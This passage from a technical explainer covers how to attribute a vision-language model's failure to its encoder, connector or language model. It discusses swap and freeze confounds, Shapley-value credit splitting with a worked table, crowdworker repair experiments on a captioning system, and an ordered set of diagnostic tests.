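Without a new connector, the test measures how well the encoder fits the old one as much as how good its features are.

Retraining the connector creates a different problem, since additional training might have helped the old encoder too. For a fair comparison, the developer should also train a new connector for the old encoder on the same data. Moving part of an old connector along with an encoder also makes it harder to tell which of them caused the result, as in the transfer test of DPO-tuned encoders.

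Swapping blocks of layers between models raises the same issue, because the layers may not work together properly. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on edited images, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they moved only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model, its accuracy was 24.3%. For this reason, they treat the result as a rough guide to where the change occurred.

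Freezing a component during training tests only whether its weights need to change. If training works just as well with the encoder frozen, the encoder may still have caused the original failure, because the language model may have learned to work around it. Similar compensation may explain why most of the gains remained when Li and colleagues froze one block of layers at a time.

Takishita and colleagues demonstrated compensation more directly in the attention-blocking experiments described earlier. They tested how well parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, could be identified from a model's states. Blocking information from the rest of the image to the relevant patches had little effect in the language model alone and a limited effect in the encoder alone, but identification dropped sharply when they did both. In the largest model, the language model compensated almost entirely for blocking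 in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but not for blocking in all of them. Someone who tested only one component at a time could wrongly conclude that this exchange of information hardly mattered.

### Why blame may have no unique answer

When components depend on each other, even perfect measurements may not be enough to divide the credit or blame between them. In an invented example, a developer has an old and a new version of both the encoder and the language model, and trains a connector for each pairing. The table gives the scores.

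| | Old language model | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 50 | 60 |
| New encoder | 58 | 75 |

Replacing the encoder adds 8 points if the developer does it first and 15 if the new language model is already in place. Replacing the language model adds 10 points if done first and 17 if done second. The two gains from replacing only one component add up to 18 points, but replacing both adds 25, so 7 points appear only when both components are new.

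The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each component's contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_{\text{encoder}} = \frac{(58-50)+(75-60)}{2} = 11.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{language model}} = \frac{(60-50)+(75-58)}{2} = 13.5$$

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among language models that work in teams, and lists four conditions that only this value satisfies. The shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares add together when two games are combined. For two components, the Shapley value splits the joint gain of 7 points equally. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show which component produced those points.

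The ranking can also be unreliable. With two components, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between the scores from replacing each one alone, here $60 - 58 = 2$ points. If each score came from its own set of 1,000 questions, this difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

The Shapley value is an average, so it can fail to show which replacements would fix a single failure. If the answer becomes correct only when both components are new, each component gets a Shapley value of ½. Each also gets ½ if replacing either one is enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses a case like the second to show that the Shapley value gives credit to a fully redundant model. Because the two cases need different repairs, the developer should look at the results for all four combinations of old and new components.

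The average may also include situations that will never arise. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) raises this objection about crediting data in AI pipelines whose stages depend on each other. For example, if the developer has already decided to adopt the new language model, the new encoder is worth 15 points, not the average of 11.5.

### Simulating repairs by hand

Swapping requires a better component that already exists. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, avoided this requirement by having crowdworkers correct the output of each component in an early image captioning system. The system had three separately trained components: a visual detector that listed words for an image, a language model that turned those words into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker that chose the best caption.

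Workers corrected the word list, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and other workers rated the final captions. The table gives results for 1,000 images.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
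| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. But the reranker had an advantage in this test, because a person who looks at the image and picks from ten captions can make up for mistakes by earlier components. This works only if one of the ten is good, and for 19.2% of the images most workers found none that fit.

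Correcting the activities clearly didn't improve the captions overall. The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images, so it is weak evidence that the corrections did harm. The language model often couldn't use the corrected words, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". In another case, workers removed the word "computer", which the detector had wrongly listed for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

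People can't correct a list of visual tokens the way they can correct a list of words. For current composite models, the nearest equivalent is to supply facts as text, as Tartaglini and colleagues did with coordinates.

Later work applies the Shapley value to systems whose parts are easier to exchange. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a test for AI agents with four modules, including planning and reasoning. The test runs all 16 combinations of default and replacement modules, then calculates each module's share of the change in success rate. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the same approach to divide the error in a loss forecast among three component models.

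Neither applies it to an encoder and a language model, where the connector complicates the calculation. Treating the connector as a third component would require eight combinations, but a connector trained for one encoder and language model may not work with any other pair. The simplest solution is to train a connector for each pairing, as in the invented example, and count it as part of that pairing.

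### An order of tests for one failure

For the question about matching curtains, it makes sense to start with tests that need only the model's answers. Steps 5 to 7 require access to its internal states or weights.

1. Ask the question several times. If the model is sometimes right more often than guessing would explain, the features probably contain enough information, since an encoder normally gives the same output for the same image. This points to the language model.

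2. Supply the missing fact as text, for example by adding that the curtains have a floral pattern. If the model still answers no, the language model is at fault, whether or not the encoder is too. If the answer becomes correct, continue.

3. Ask directly whether the curtains have a pattern, using both the original photograph and a copy edited to show plain curtains. If the model is right about both, the visual tokens contain the pattern, and the language model failed to use it when comparing the curtains with the sofa. If it is wrong about either, any component could be responsible.

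4. Enlarge the part of the photograph that shows the curtains and ask again. A correct answer suggests that the encoder missed the detail at the original size. It isn't conclusive, because enlarging the curtains also removes distractions that may have affected the language model.

5. Probe the encoder's features and then the visual tokens. This requires many labeled photographs of plain and patterned curtains, because one failure can't train a probe. If even a flexible probe with access to all the patches can't find the pattern in the encoder's features, the encoder is the likely cause. If the pattern is in those features but not in the visual tokens, suspect the connector. If it is in both, suspect the language model.

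6. Use patching to locate the fault within the language model. The original and edited photographs may not work for this, because the model answers no to both. The recovery formula divides by the difference between the two runs' scores, which would be close to zero. Patch similar pairs that the model gets right instead, then check where the states in the failed pair stop changing as they should.

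7. Repair the suspected component and test the model again. If the repair replaces the encoder, train a new connector for both the old and the new encoder. A successful repair shows that changing this component was enough, but another repair might have worked too. If neither the encoder nor the language model fixes the answer alone, test both together before ruling either out.
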